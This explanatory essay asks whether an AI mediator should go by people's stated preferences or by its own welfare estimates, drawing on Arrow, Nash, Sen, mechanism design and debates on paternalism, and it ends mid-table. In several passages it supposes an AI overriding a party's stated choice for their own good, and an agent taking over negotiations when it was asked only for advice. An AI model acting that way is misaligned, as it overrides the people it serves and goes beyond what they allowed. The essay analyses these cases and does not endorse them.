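# Should an AI that mediates between people go by what they say they want or by what it thinks is good for them?

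## What the question is, and the ideas needed to answer it

A mediator proposes or decides an outcome for several parties without acting for only one of them. Family mediators do this for divorcing couples, and AI systems have begun to do it when they draw up a rota or draft a statement for a group that disagrees. A mediator can go by each person's stated preference, which is what they say they want, whether as a ranking, a score, a bid or a sentence. It can also go by estimated welfare, which is its own judgement of how well the person's life would go under each outcome. Most of the time the two agree. When they differ, following stated preferences can leave people worse off than necessary. Following the estimate instead can amount to paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice for their own good. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have long worked on parts of this problem,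 as have economists who study how to get honest answers from people with a stake in the result.

### An illustration: two workers and three rotas

In an invented case, an AI system assigns shifts to two workers, Ana and Ben, by choosing rota X, Y or Z. Each worker scores each rota, and a score of zero represents the outcome if they don't agree and the manager brings in temporary staff. The system also estimates how well each worker would fare under each rota. Ben looks after his father in the evenings but plays this down when he gives his scores, so the system rates Z, the rota with free evenings, higher for him than he does. It also judges that the choice of rota would make less difference to Ana's life than her scores suggest.

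| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's stated score | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's stated score | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum of stated scores | **12** | 11 | 6 |
| Product of stated scores | 20 | **30** | 0 |
| Ana's estimated welfare | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben's estimated welfare | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Sum of estimated welfare | 7 | 9 | **13** |

The mediator chooses X if it adds up the stated scores, Y if it multiplies them, and Z if it adds up the welfare estimates. All three rules have serious defenders.

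Ben's father is only part of the reason the system moves to Z. The system also has to decide that Ana would mind Z less than she says. If it used the estimates for Ben but kept Ana's scores as she gave them, the totals would be 11, 10 and 9, and X would still win.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding the scores treats one of Ana's points as worth the same as one of Ben's. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Suppose Ben multiplies all his scores by ten, to 20, 50 and 60. The order and proportions of his scores stay the same, but the sums become 30, 56 and 60, so Z now wins. Ben may be exaggerating, he may use bigger numbers than Ana does, or he may have ten times as much at stake, and a mediator that has only the scores cannot tell which.

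Many economists responded by refusing to make the comparison. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of the modern theory of collective choice, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the neoclassical economics of the time. (A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome.) Without such comparisons, a mediator in the example knows only that Ana ranks the options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, Y, X. These opposite rankings give the mediator very little to work with. Arrow proved a more general result, which *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) restates. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking can respect unanimity, compare any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person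 a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet these conditions if it uses some comparisons between people. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk, and the weights in that sum represent the comparisons.

Where the weights should come from is a separate question. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the same rankings can fit several systems of comparable utilities, each with its own unit. A planner who sees only the rankings may therefore have several equally valid objectives to choose from.

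One common fix is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then add them. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) discusses this rule, usually called relative utilitarianism. Ana's scores become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.75 and 1. Y wins with 1.35 against 1 for each of the others, and Ben's tenfold inflation has no effect. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* that, when preferences have a top and a bottom, this is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. He also doubts that everyday comparisons of welfare work this way, and the example suggests why. If the welfare estimates are rescaled in the same way, X and Z tie at 1 and Y gets 0.875, because the rule ignores the fact that Ana's estimates span two points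 and Ben's span eight.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Multiplying the scores does without the comparison altogether. The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect to get out of a bargain, and answered with the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the no-deal outcome:

(Ana's utility − her no-deal utility) × (Ben's utility − his no-deal utility)

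If Ben multiplies his scores by ten, every product rises tenfold, to 200, 300 and 0, and Y still wins.

Nash derived the product from more basic conditions. The utilities describe attitudes to risk. Ana's 6 for Y means she would be indifferent between getting Y for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. These numbers have no natural unit, so Nash required that the solution not depend on the units. He also required that no other deal be better for both parties, that the two gain equally when their positions are symmetrical, and that removing some of the rejected deals not change which deal is chosen.

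The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the deal with the highest product of gains is at (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) would have a higher product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region where gains add up to at most 2. In that region, only (1, 1) satisfies both efficiency and symmetry, and it remains the solution when the extra deals are removed.

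The argument works only if lotteries are allowed. If Ana and Ben accepted them, the exact solution would be a lottery that picks Y with probability 11/12 and X with probability 1/12, though this would raise the product only from 30 to 30.08. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, characterises the solution for fixed lists of options like theirs.

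Because the rule is immune to inflated scores, it also ignores real differences in stakes. If Ben truly has ten times as much at stake, that does not change which option has the highest product, so a mediator who wants need to count has to get the comparison from another source. The result also depends heavily on the no-deal outcome. Suppose Ana convinces the system that no deal would be worth 5 to her because she has other work lined up. Her gains shrink to 5 for X and 1 for Y, and she would rather walk away than take Z. The products for X and Y become 10 and 5, so X wins.

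### Why people misstate what they want

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. A mediator usually has to ask people about their tastes, and they know their answers affect what they get. Under the product rule, Ana can win X by marking Y down from 6 to 3, which makes the products 20 for X and 15 for Y. Ben can reply by marking X down to 0. If Ana then marks Y down to 0 as well, every product is zero and the rule ranks every rota equal to no deal.

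Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with this. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages. A mechanism that asks people directly for their private information is incentive compatible if honesty is in each person's interest when the others are honest. Theorists looking for the best mechanism need to consider only mechanisms of this kind, because one of them can match whatever a more complicated mechanism achieves in equilibrium. This result is called the revelation principle.

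The Academy's example is the sale of a piano. Erika owns it, Peter may want it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between. Erika does better by naming a little more than her true value, and Peter by naming a little less than his. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even with the best simple bidding strategies they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does. They lose 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both, but only about 16 per cent of the total gain, because the lost sales are the ones that would have benefited them least. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can do better.

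A procedure is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misstating their preferences, whatever the others do. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that this is nearly unattainable, and Satterthwaite reached the result independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that if a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes, involves no chance and places no limit on voters' preferences, it can be strategy-proof only by making one voter a dictator. Rules that use chance can avoid this. If a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben picks the rota, neither has any reason to lie. But X and Z then each come up half the time, which by their own scores is worth 5 to Ana and 4 to Ben on average. Both would do better with Y, which is worth 6 to Ana and 5 to Ben.

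An AI mediator that holds conversations instead of collecting ballots has the same problem, because Gibbard's more general theorem covers any procedure without chance in which the participants' actions determine the outcome, whatever those actions are. Switching to estimated welfare doesn't help much if the estimate rests on what Ben tells the system about his father, since Ben can distort that too.

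Mechanism design mostly assumes that people know what they want and misstate it for gain. Ben's scores in the table understate his stake in Z, but he gains nothing from this. If he has not thought the matter through, a rule that rewards honesty will not help.

### Preferences, choices and welfare

A mediator who distrusts what Ben says might look at what he does. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, an option counts as at least as good as another if the person chose it when the other was available. But choices can mislead too. The entry gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines dessert when the basket holds only one apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Anyone who reads her first choice literally will conclude that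 she would rather have nothing than an apple. Ben may likewise accept late shifts out of politeness.

An informed preference is one that a person can form with accurate information and some careful thought. Fumagalli distinguishes it from an actual preference, which is whatever the person wants at the time, and from an ideal preference, which they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning (*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, 2025). He defends the informed version and regards the ideal one as untenable. The informed version is also more practical for a mediator, because it can tell Ben what late shifts would do to his week and then ask him again, whereas Ben couldn't say what he would want if he knew everything and could reason without limit.

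Fumagalli also separates two views of how preferences bear on welfare. On the first, getting what you prefer is what makes your life go well. On the second, preferences are evidence of what is good for people, because those who seek their own good and judge it well tend to prefer it. Under the second view, a mediator can weigh Ben's statement against other evidence and sometimes conclude that the other evidence is stronger. Under the first, the mediator can only ask whether Ben has stated the right preference, such as the one he would have if he were better informed.

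This question rests on a disagreement about what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes difficult cases for each.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Ben's scores are something like forecasts of how he will feel, and a system with good data on how carers cope with late shifts might forecast better than he does. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed they were real. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. A mediator that aimed only at contentment would have no reason to avoid telling Ben a comforting falsehood about his father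 if it kept him happy.

According to desire theories, welfare is getting what you want, so on the simplest version a person's preferences and welfare almost coincide. If Ben wants Z only as much as he says, then 6 is the right figure and the system's 9 is a mistake. But a man raised in a monastery since early childhood might stay on as a monk, rather than leave to work as a cook or gardener, because he has no conception of life outside. It seems quite possible that he would have been better off leaving. Cases like this lead desire theorists to define welfare as getting what you would want if you were informed about your options. Yet a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options might still want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, but those who don't will need some other theory.

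Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On these theories, what is good for Ben can differ greatly from what he says he wants, depending on what is on the list. Critics call such theories elitist. Some defenders reply that an item on the list benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. Others put autonomy on the list, in which case overruling Ben reduces his welfare in one respect even when the system is right about everything else.

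So the difference between Ben's 6 and the system's 9 depends on which theory is true, and we cannot settle that question by collecting more data about Ben.

Ben may want free evenings more for his father's sake than for his own, in which case Z satisfies his preference without benefiting him as much. People choose out of duty and concern for others as well as self-interest, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences doubts that preference can be tied closely to both choice and welfare. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* warns that if a society bases its interpersonal comparisons on preferences about other people, it inherits any prejudices its members hold about race, gender or class.

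A mediator could have the right theory of what is good for people, and estimate it accurately, and still not be justified in acting on that estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid all interference with how they run their own lives. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to that position.

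### Correction, override and trade-off

Suppose the system asks Ben whether his scores took his father into account. Ben says he left that out because he thought the manager would hold it against him, and he raises Z to 9. This is a correction, because it changes the record to match what Ben meant without changing his aim.

In a different version of the story, Ben wants the overtime that comes with X, asks for X, and fully understands how it will affect his evenings. The system gives him Z because it judges that Z is better for him. This is an override, which means the mediator chooses against a party's stated preference because it estimates that another outcome is better for that same party. An override is paternalism, and the usual objections to paternalism fully apply.

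The example in the table contains no override. Z ranks first for Ben and last for Ana, both in their own scores and in the system's estimates. When the system picks Z, it gives Ana less of what she wants so that Ben gets more, which is a trade-off between parties. Ana may call that unfair. She may also resent that the system wrote 4 where she wrote 0, rather than believing her about her own week. But the system has not acted against her wishes for her own good, and her objection is to the weight it gave each side.

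The system may have mixed motives for refusing Ben X. As a rough test, if it would still refuse him without Ana to consider, it is overriding him.

Predicting what someone would say is different from estimating what would be good for them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a divided group. A model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a second step combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Fixing a wrongly predicted ranking corrects an error, but the designers still face trade-offs in how to combine the rankings, with options ranging from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting participant.

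Mediators face trade-offs of this kind because they serve several parties, whereas a representative acts for one party in dealings with others. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for public deliberation, notes that participants with a mediator still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, while a representative can do that work for them. If Ana had her own agent, it would not have to balance her interests against Ben's, but it could still go against her wishes for her own good. In an experiment with 243 people, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that participants most liked having an AI advisor whose recommendations they could change or ignore, but earned the most when an autonomous delegate negotiated for them. If Ana asked only for advice and her agent took over her negotiations, it would have decent evidence that she would earn more, but it would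 still need some reason to think that earning more was her goal.

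## Amartya Sen on what preferences and welfare each leave out

An agent that takes over Ana's negotiations because she will earn more has already decided that her earnings are what counts. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1998, has written about this kind of choice since the 1970s. He calls the facts that a moral or social judgement may take into account its informational basis. Facts outside that basis make no difference to the judgement, however much they matter to the people concerned.

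### Testing a principle by what it excludes

Sen tests a principle by comparing two situations that are identical in every fact the principle uses. Anyone who applies the principle has to judge them alike. If they differ in some other way that clearly matters, the principle needs more information, and combining the same facts more cleverly won't fix it. Sen worked this out in *On Weights and Measures* (1977), *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979) and *Informational Analysis of Moral Principles* (1979). *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture, applies the test to the leading theories of equality.

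Sen mainly argues against welfarism, the view that people's utilities in a state of affairs are all you need to know to judge how good it is. Utilitarianism is one version, which adds the utilities up. The three rules that picked different rotas for Ana and Ben are all welfarist if we read the scores as utilities, because they use no other information. They differ in whose scores they use and how they combine them.

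### Why Arrow's theorem needs ignorance

Arrow's theorem depends on a very narrow informational basis, and a short proof that Sen often used makes it easy to see where. Call a group decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever every member of the group does. Respect for unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Now split a decisive group into two parts, and suppose people rank three options like this:

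| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | x, y, z |
| The other part | z, x, y |
| Everyone outside the group | y, z, x |

The whole group prefers x to y, so society does too. Society must also rank x against z. If it puts x above z, the people in the top row have prevailed over everyone else. If it doesn't, then z is at least as good as x, and x is better than y, so z is better than y and the people in the middle row have prevailed over everyone else. A preliminary lemma shows that a group that prevails over everyone else on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated splitting ends with a single person, the dictator.

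The lemma holds because the rule can use only information about which people rank one option above another. If the people in the top row win on x against z once, they must win whenever everyone ranks x and z the same way, whether they are starving or bored. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if the rule can use numerical scores for the strength of each person's preferences but can't compare one person's scores with another's.

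Two kinds of comparison make a solution possible. Suppose one option would give two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another would give them 3 and 2. A mediator given their rankings of the options learns only that they disagree.

| What the mediator can compare | A rule this makes possible | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Prefer an option if everyone does (the Pareto principle) | None |
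| Levels (who is worse off) | Favour the worst-off, then the next worst-off (leximin) | (3, 2) |
| Differences (who gains or loses more) | Add up the utilities | (10, 1) |

A mediator can know who is better off without knowing how much each person would gain or lose, or the reverse. Squaring all four numbers keeps their order but changes the gap between each person's two numbers. Adding 100 to both of the second person's numbers keeps those gaps but makes that person the better off of the two.

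Each rule leaves out information that the other uses. Sen points out that leximin favours (3, 2) over both (10, 1) and (4, 1), even though the better-off person gives up seven units in the first case and one in the second. It also favours the worst-off person against any number of others. Sen proved that a rule can't give the worse-off person priority over exactly one other person and leave larger conflicts open, if it must work for all possible utilities and rank two options without considering the rest. Under those conditions, priority over one person implies priority over a million.

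### Two men and one income

Sen uses a case about disability to argue that mixing the two rules would still fall short. Suppose, for illustration, that two men share an income of 100. One gets utility equal to the square root of his income, and the other, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from any given income. To maximise total utility, a mediator gives the disabled man 20 and the other man 80, so the disabled man has less income and also gets less utility from any given amount. Under leximin the shares are reversed, and each man has a utility of about 4.5. John Rawls, the political philosopher, compared people by their primary goods, which are things anyone would want, such as income and liberties. On that measure, an equal split is fair and the disability is irrelevant.

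Now suppose the disabled man has a sunny temperament, or low expectations, and is as satisfied with his life as the other man. Extra income still does less for him. He no longer has a claim under leximin, he never had one under the utilitarian sum, and he has as many primary goods as anyone. Many people would still think he should get help with moving about. If they are right, his claim rests on what he is able to do, which none of these theories takes into account.

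Other claims have nothing to do with how well anyone's life goes. A woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her may be well off already. She argues that she should get it because she does the same work. A mediator who looked only at utilities could count her annoyance but could not take her argument into account.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

People also have claims over their own affairs. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see your walls white. In his 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen considered a very mild version of this idea, in which at least two people each get the final say over at least one pair of options. He proved that if people may hold any preferences at all, no rule can guarantee even that much while also respecting the Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one option to another,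 society should too) and avoiding cycles, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation of the odd preferences. Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

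Prude gets to decide whether he or nobody reads the book, and he would choose nobody. Lewd gets to decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he would choose to read it. Respecting both choices ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto principle ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which makes the ranking a cycle. Econlib, an online economics library, describes this cycle as tying the liberal society in knots.

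A mediator could break the cycle by asking why both men prefer Prude as the reader. Prude would rather not read the book himself, and Lewd would like to. They agree only because of what each wants the other to do. If the mediator sets those wishes aside, Lewd reads the book and Prude leaves it alone. Rawls would disregard such wishes completely when they amount to pleasure in someone else's lesser liberty. Sen thinks the argument doesn't require going that far. Giving such a preference less weight than an equally strong one about a person's own life already breaks with welfarism, because it makes the source of a preference matter as well as its strength.

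A mediator that sets these wishes aside has decided that some of what the two men want is not theirs to settle. This isn't paternalism, since the mediator need not think the result is good for either man. Nor is it a trade-off between them, because both get an outcome they rank below another that was available. But the mediator shouldn't discard every preference that involves another person, or it would discard Ben's wish for free evenings, which he wants for his father's sake. Ben is entitled to arrange his own evenings, whoever benefits, whereas Prude has no such claim over what Lewd reads.

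Many critics of Sen reply that the two men could trade. Prude promises to read the book, Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this to what happens if each does as he likes. On this view, the right to decide what to read includes the right to give up that choice in a bargain. Sen answered that each man would be tempted to cheat, Prude by leaving the book shut and Lewd by reading it anyway, so someone would have to police what two adults read in private. He also doubted that people who care about liberty would always want such a contract just because it matches their preferences. A mediator can at least offer them the deal and see whether they accept.

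Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would backfire. If Prude insists that nobody read the book, Lewd can insist on reading it himself, which is Prude's worst outcome, so Prude does better to waive his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because no outcome is worse for him than the one it protects him from. Prude's waiver removes the cycle, but the result is the same as with the trade. Prude reads a book he doesn't want to read because of what Lewd would otherwise do with his own time.

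Sen's own solution, from 1976, limits the Pareto principle instead. Someone who respects other people's rights may have opinions about what others read and still not want those opinions to count. Sen showed that the conflict disappears if at least one person takes this attitude. This solution fits mediation well, because the mediator can ask Prude whether he wants his view of Lewd's reading to affect the outcome. If neither man will set aside his view of the other's reading, the mediator has to choose between letting each man decide what he reads and accepting the outcome they both prefer.

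### Preferences that have shrunk to fit

Sen has doubts about preferences even when they concern only a person's own life. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, in Bengal. Sen (1992) recalls in *Objectivity and Position* that many widowers complained of being in "indifferent health", while hardly any widows did.

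These answers alone can't show whether the widows were understating their problems, so Sen turns to death rates, which don't depend on what people say. At the time of his lecture, Indian women died at higher rates than men from a few months after birth until about age 35 or 40. Yet they reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. Indian states showed the same mismatch between death rates and reported illness. Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, but by far the highest rate of reported illness in India. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had very high death rates and little reported illness. People in the United States reported more illness than people in Kerala when the two were compared disease by disease.

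Part of the difference between places may be real, since people who live longer have more time to develop chronic conditions. Sen also points out that people who can read and who see doctors regularly learn to recognise illness, an explanation that has little to do with lowered hopes. Someone who doesn't know she is anaemic needs a blood test. If she knows but has stopped wanting anything better because nothing better seems possible, her preference is adaptive, meaning it has shrunk to fit poor circumstances. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) observes that people in lasting hardship have good reason to limit their desires to what looks feasible, because it spares them disappointment. A mediator that measures how far those desires are satisfied will then find little wrong.

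Sen argues that, other things equal, a person who gives less value to their own well-being will get a worse deal in bargaining. The Nash product from the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose a couple has 12 hours of rest a week to divide, and without an agreement neither gets any. If each values only their own rest, the product is highest at six hours each. If the wife counts an hour of her husband's rest as worth a quarter of her own, and he counts only his own, the mediator maximises (her hours + ¼ of his hours) × his hours, which gives her four hours and him eight. Even a mediator who followed the rule perfectly would give the husband more rest because he cares less about his wife's rest than she does about his. Sen adds that such arrangements tend to last, because whoever does well in one round often gains education or outside earnings that strengthen their position in the next.

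The philosopher Serene Khader examines a problem with the idea of adaptive preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Telling a woman that her preference is adaptive can sound like telling her that she doesn't know her own mind, when often she does. She may eat last because her place in the household depends on it, and resent it every day. She still wants more but is taking the best deal she can get, so she needs better options rather than better preferences. Uma Narayan made a similar point about women who veil, who may dislike some of the practice's burdens, value some of what it brings, and bargain within it. Elizabeth Barnes has raised the same objection about disabled people. If observers assume that a disabled life must be worse, they will treat any disabled person's report of being happy as evidence of adaptation, and nothing that person could say would count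 against the assumption.

Barnes's argument applies to Sen's example of the contented disabled man. Sen explains the man's satisfaction by temperament, low expectations or religious belief, and doesn't consider that he might be right about his life. But Sen's conclusion doesn't require the man to be wrong, because someone can be entirely happy and still be unable to get into the library.

Khader reserves the concept of adaptive preferences for those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. She also wants the people concerned to help identify these preferences. If a mediator following her approach suspected that a preference was adaptive, it would ask what options the person thinks she has and try to add some. Whether the person endorses any resulting change after living with it would be further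 evidence of whether the suspicion was right.

### Giving up welfare on purpose

The wife who takes four hours of rest may have learned to put herself last, or she may love her husband, know that he is exhausted, and have decided that he needs the rest more. The scores and the effect on her health are the same in both cases.

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures (published in 1985), Sen argues that we should consider both a person's well-being and their agency, and that neither can replace the other. Well-being is how the person's own life is going. Agency is the person's pursuit of whatever goals they have reason to adopt, which can include other people's welfare or a political cause. A campaigner on hunger strike has low well-being but may be doing exactly what she set out to do. An accurate estimate of her welfare would include the damage to her body but not her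 purpose, so a mediator that relied on it would conclude that someone should feed her.

Sen also separates what people achieve from their freedom to achieve it. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the resulting fourfold scheme, which covers achievement and freedom for both well-being and agency. The hunger striker's well-being is low, but she has the freedom to be well because she could eat. Her success as an agent depends on whether her cause advances, and her freedom as an agent depends on whether the authorities let her protest. A famine victim may be eating just as little, but he can't choose to eat, and his hunger doesn't serve a cause he has chosen.

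Stated preferences may understate what would be good for a person, and estimated welfare may leave out what the person is trying to do. Sen doesn't give a formula for combining the two. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* he allows that a sense of duty can matter in its own right, but insists that nobody should take it as proof that the person is doing well. A mediator following that advice would record separately that the wife wants her husband to rest and that she is short of sleep. It could then respect her choice without assuming that she is fine.

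### Capabilities, and who chooses the list

Sen instead compares people by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable disease, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community and appearing in public without shame. Income is only a means to these capabilities, and people need different amounts of it to achieve the same ones. Satisfaction is a reaction to capabilities, and people can be very satisfied even when theirs are poor. The contented disabled man lacks the capability to move about, whereas the hunger striker is able to be well nourished but has chosen not to be.

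A mediator then has to decide which capabilities count, and how much. Sen called this a serious problem when he introduced the idea in 1979. No weights are needed when one option leaves everyone at least as able in every respect. Otherwise, he expected the weights to depend partly on preferences people broadly share and partly on their society's conventions. The need to choose and weigh capabilities worries critics who see the capability approach as a new way for experts to decide what is good for others. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has published a list of ten central capabilities, which others can at least inspect.

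In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, a later paper, Sen considers whether the capability approach needs a complete list of capabilities. He accepts lists drawn up for particular purposes, such as a study of poverty. He objects to one fixed list that theorists choose in advance, without public discussion, because he thinks discussion is how a society finds out what it values and notices what it has missed. Baujard and Gilardone (2016) go further and argue that Sen is "not a capability theorist". In their view, readers who search his work for a working measure of capability overlook his contribution to the theory of democratic legitimacy, especially his idea of positional objectivity.

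A claim is positionally objective if anyone in the same position would observe the same thing. For example, the moon looks small to anyone on the earth. Sen treats reports about health similarly. A widow's report is good evidence of how her health seems from her position, but a fuller assessment has to combine it with other evidence. How much authority the report has depends on the subject. A doctor can hardly diagnose you with pain you don't feel, but may well find a disease you haven't noticed. A mediator could likewise defer to Ben on whether late shifts exhaust him, but check his guess about how often they will occur.

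Public discussion may fail to correct adaptive preferences, because people who have learned not to complain may not complain there either. Sen reports that when researchers asked rural Indian women about inequality between the sexes, the women typically saw little of it, and some commentators concluded that there was none. He answers that paid work outside the home and political organising can change such views quickly, and that people within the same society already disagree about them, so the criticism need not come from outsiders. But public discussion may take years and involve thousands of people. A mediator with two parties and a rota to finish by Friday has to work with whatever list and weights it already has. At most, it can show them to the parties and let them object.

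## Experiments on paternalism, and a rule for when an estimate beats a statement

Suppose the mediator uses its list and weights to conclude that Ben should work fewer late shifts than he asks for. Whether it may act on that conclusion is an old question. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that others may restrain an adult to prevent harm to other people, but that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason.

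### Interfering with people who know what they are doing

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* recounts Mill's argument that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own life, while outsiders rely on "general presumptions". Ben knows how tired a late shift leaves him, while a scheduling system has to estimate it from how tired late shifts leave carers in general. The argument gets weaker as the outsider learns more, and a system with years of Ben's calendar and messages has a lot of information about him. Mill's other argument, which doesn't depend on who knows more, is that people develop their judgement by using it and that a plan of life has some value just because it is the person's own.

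Mill allowed an exception when someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which covers such cases, from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because the person is ignorant or drunk, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft version. Soft paternalism would allow the mediator to step in if Ben asks for late shifts because he has misread the timetable, but only hard paternalism would allow it if he wants the overtime and knows how the shifts will affect him.

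Economists use the same terms differently. For them, hard paternalism means removing an option, and soft paternalism means giving advice or changing how the options are presented. Taking an option away from someone who has misunderstood it is therefore soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense but hard paternalism in the economists' sense.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and customers take more of whatever they notice first, so the manager might as well pick an order that is good for them. A nudge changes behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Automatic enrolment in American retirement plans, for example, raised participation among new employees from 49 to 86 per cent, according to *Mecha-nudges for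 Machines* (2026). Thaler and Sunstein say their aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

To apply this standard, the manager has to know how customers would judge if the display did not affect them. Thaler and Sunstein point to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that such decisions might depend on the display too.

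In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. This doesn't show whether they really prefer an apple or a Mars bar.

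Infante and colleagues think that economists who look for the true preference are imagining a perfectly rational person trapped inside each of us. They ask the reader to picture Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer, with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control. Joe would know everything about cream cake, but he might still be more likely to want a slice when it is right in front of him. They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as a household buying the same energy on a more expensive tariff, because we can safely assume it would rather pay less.

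*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that we can search for true preferences without assuming an inner person, if we take rationality to mean that preferences are coherent with one another. But requiring coherence would only give the mug's owner a single price, without determining what that price should be.

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person only if she consistently chooses it when conditions that shouldn't matter change, after discarding choices made in confusion or distraction. Suppose one person had both mug prices. By this criterion she is better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the mug and $5 can't be ranked. Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful", but a mediator could still use it to find where a person has no settled judgement. A mediator that gave her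 the mug instead of $5 for her own good would be relying on somebody else's view.

Other economists would correct people's answers for bias. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to hypothetical questions contradict one another. The doctor would estimate how far common biases had shaped the answers, remove their effect by calculation and act on the result. Asking the patient to reconsider would be better but is impossible here, while Ben can still be asked.

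### People who limit other people's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people in Cologne the power to decide which of three payments a later participant could choose. One of the menus looked like this:

| Option | Today | In six months | Share who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
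| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

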